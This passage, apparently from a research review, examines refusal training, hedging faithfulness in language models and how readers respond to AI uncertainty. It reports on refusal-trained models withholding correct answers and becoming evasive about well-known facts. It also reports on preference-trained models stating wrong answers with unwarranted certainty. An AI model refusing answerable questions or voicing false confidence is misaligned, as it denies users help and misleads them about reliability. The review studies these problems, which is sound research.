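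The trained models also refused 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, for example because they mention invented concepts. Ordinary fine-tuned models refused 1% to 35%, even when the prompt allowed refusals. But a model that refused every question would score 100% on this test, and an invented concept is probably easier for a model to detect than its own unreliable recall of a real person's birthday.

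Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy only on the questions a model answered, so their figures don't show how many right answers the model withheld. Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" training and the *InFact* method allow a fuller comparison. The last column of the table shows the right answers lost for an equally large cut in wrong answers in the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71.

| Model and test | Wrong answers removed | Right answers lost | Right answers lost in the simulation |
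|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S (Gekhman and colleagues) | 61% | 16% | about 30% |
| Llama 1B, TriviaQA (*InFact*) | 56% | 15% | about 25% |
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA (*InFact*) | 57% | 13% | about 27% |
| Llama 1B, PopQA (*InFact*) | 48% | 11% | about 19% |
| Llama 8B, PopQA (*InFact*) | 69% | 8% | about 40% |

The models in these experiments lost far fewer correct answers by refusing than the simulated model did. The *InFact* training may also have improved some answers, which would hide part of the loss. The simulated model removed 80% of its wrong answers, more than any of these models did, and avoiding each further error means losing more correct answers as the target becomes stricter.

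This training works poorly on some errors. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, Llama declined questions that had led to associated hallucinations about as rarely as questions it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals separated the two about as well as random refusals would have.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that receive retrieved documents, training them to refuse questions they still can't answer. In any setting, the refusal labels can go out of date because they describe what a model knew at one moment. Yona and colleagues point out that training a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it does know teaches false doubt. They also warn that refusal training on obscure questions often makes models evasive about well-known facts.

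### Whether the wording matches the doubt

A hedge keeps the answer, so a model that hedges doesn't have to give up right answers to warn about wrong ones. But the hedge has to appear where the doubt is. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure this. For a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

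*Decisiveness* is the probability a reader would assign to the claim, judging only by its wording. *Confidence* is the share of 20 further answers from the same model that don't contradict the claim.

Suppose a model answers "March 10, 1879" when asked for Einstein's birthday, and 8 of 20 further answers agree, so its confidence is 0.4. If it states the date plainly, decisiveness is about 1 and faithfulness is 0.4. If it adds a hedge that readers take to mean a 50% chance, faithfulness rises to 0.9, although the date is still wrong.

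The measure compares a model's wording with the consistency of its answers, not with the truth. Gemma's consistent but wrong birth year for Harold Urey would therefore get the highest faithfulness score if the model stated it without hedging.

The overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence from 0 to 1. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, and so does one that hedges at random. The researchers tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored 0.52 to 0.57 because they didn't hedge. Asking for hedges helped a little. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one set but only 0.59 on the other, and GPT-4 reached 0.63 at best. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and left inconsistent ones unhedged.

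*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores were 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each set. Larger models scored only slightly higher than smaller ones from the same family. Two techniques designed to make confidence match accuracy lowered faithfulness to between 0.10 and 0.29, so a method that improves one kind of calibration can worsen the other.

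The MetaFaith method adds a general instruction that describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. The table shows PopQA scores with the better of two sets of instructions.

| Model | Simple request to hedge | With examples of hedges | With the full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
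| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

More than half of each improvement came from instructions that only covered hedging language. Describing the model as self-aware added the rest.

An automatic judge rated how decisive each answer sounded, and these ratings are rough. On 300 hedged answers, the ratings from the judge in *MetaFaith* had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings. When Liu and colleagues tried the 2024 study's scoring method, the correlation was only 0.21. People also differ substantially in how much doubt they read into the same hedge, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025).

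### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Training has produced higher scores than prompting. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on answers whose hedges already match the model's confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards instead.

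Their method works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question and gives a confidence figure for each sentence.
2. It earns a reward when these figures match how consistently it makes the same claims. Smaller rewards for accuracy and other qualities discourage it from getting worse at the task.
3. The model predicts what share of its confidence figures will match. If an answer is more faithful than average, the training signal for its faithfulness is multiplied by 2 − (predicted share − actual share)².
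4. After training, a second model turns the confidence figures into hedges.

The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten sets, including SimpleQA. The table gives average faithfulness and accuracy.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
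| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Rewards without step 3 | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Full method, confidence as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| Full method, confidence in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Even with a MetaFaith prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. They were much more accurate than the small models, at 69% and 78%. An 8-billion-parameter model can thus be better than a leading one at signalling doubt, even though its answers are far less accurate.

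The size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper uses a revised version of the faithfulness score, yet all ten of its starting scores for Llama are identical to those in *MetaFaith* for the best simple prompts. If the researchers carried over the old scores, part of Llama's gain comes from the change of measure. Step 3 may also help for a simpler reason than self-knowledge. It nearly doubles the weight on faithfulness even when the model judges itself badly, because a prediction that is off by 0.4 only lowers the multiplier from 2 to 1.84.

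### Counting only confident errors

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues propose counting an error as a hallucination only if the model states it confidently. They regard a properly hedged error as a hypothesis for the reader to consider. Hedging gives the model a third option besides answering plainly and declining. They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust for separating firm diagnoses from guesses rather than for knowing everything.

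Consider again the 100 answers with 60% confidence, assuming that every hedge fits the model's doubt.

| Response | Right answers given | False answers given | Hallucinations, if every error counts | Hallucinations, if only confident errors count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State all 100 plainly | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hedge all 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Decline all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hedging keeps all 60 right answers, but it also leaves the 40 false dates on the page. The proposed definition just no longer counts them as hallucinations. Someone who copies a false date into a spreadsheet will likely drop the word "probably", and the next reader will see the date stated as fact. Giving only the correct year would avoid the error, but it would also remove the day from the 60 answers that had it right.

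Some errors would still count as hallucinations under the proposal. Gemma's wrong year for Urey would be one, because the model answered consistently, which gave no grounds for hedging. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. They also reject hedging every answer equally.

Under this definition, a falling hallucination rate could mean either fewer false dates or more hedges. Reporting the number of false answers separately would distinguish the two. Whether hedged false answers do less harm depends on who reads them.

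### What readers do with "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran an experiment with 404 people after publicly registering its design and analysis. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For some participants, the researchers added a hedge to half of the AI's answers, including both right and wrong ones.

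People who saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. According to a follow-up analysis, the gain came from less reliance on the AI's wrong answers, though some reliance remained. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

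The hedges in this experiment contained no information about which answers were right. They probably helped by making people more cautious about an AI that was wrong half the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same caution would mostly apply to right answers and could do more harm than good.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested that effect more directly with a quiz on the capitals of little-known countries. They showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI's answers. Participants chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time both when it sounded certain and when it answered plainly. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. People are therefore likely to rely on a plainly stated false date about as often as on one introduced with "I'm certain".

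Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. In two groups, five of the first 20 answers had misleading wording.

| Use of hedges | Good choices in the early rounds | Good choices in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers sounded certain | 76% | 86% |
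| Five right answers had hedges | 66% | 98% |

People chose well 97% of the time when the hedges were accurate throughout. Hedges on right answers made people rely on those answers less, but people recovered once the hedges became accurate. False certainty did more lasting damage. These figures may somewhat overstate how well people choose, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones. A capital is also easy to look up, but a reader who distrusts a correct birthday for an obscure artist may find no other source.

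Yona and colleagues suggest attaching doubt to a particular detail, such as a date, so that it doesn't get in the way of the rest of a long answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gives a reason to test this first. In its large experiment, marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors, while marking the uncertainty of the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) also cites research in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. Hedging can make an AI seem more honest, and therefore more believable, even when its answer is false.

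### Marks for sounding certain

Assistants learn partly from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answer people would choose. The assistant then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Zhou and colleagues gave an openly available reward model questions about capitals, paired with different opening phrases.

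| Opening | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain, such as "It's" | 4.03 |
| Certain, such as "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Doubtful, such as "I think it's" | −1.86 |

The penalty for hedging couldn't depend on whether the answer was right, because the responses contained only the opening words. A model trained to score well on this reward model would learn to drop its hedges wherever they appeared.

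In the human comparisons behind the reward model, the bias was much smaller. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, people chose doubtful text 9% less often than plain text. Hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, so these figures don't prove that people disliked the hedges themselves.

Changes during training fit the same explanation. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while versions trained on human preferences did the reverse. When the researchers asked nine models to include their level of certainty in answers to exam questions, on average 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong. Most of the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, but Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, two of the smaller ones, did the opposite.

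People seem to prefer well-placed hedges to badly placed ones. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers 83% of the time over answers produced by simply asking the model to hedge. In the 2026 reinforcement-learning study, human judges found the rewritten hedges more helpful than those from fine-tuning in 95% of comparisons. Both tests compared one way of hedging with another, so neither shows whether people would choose a well-hedged answer over an unhedged one.
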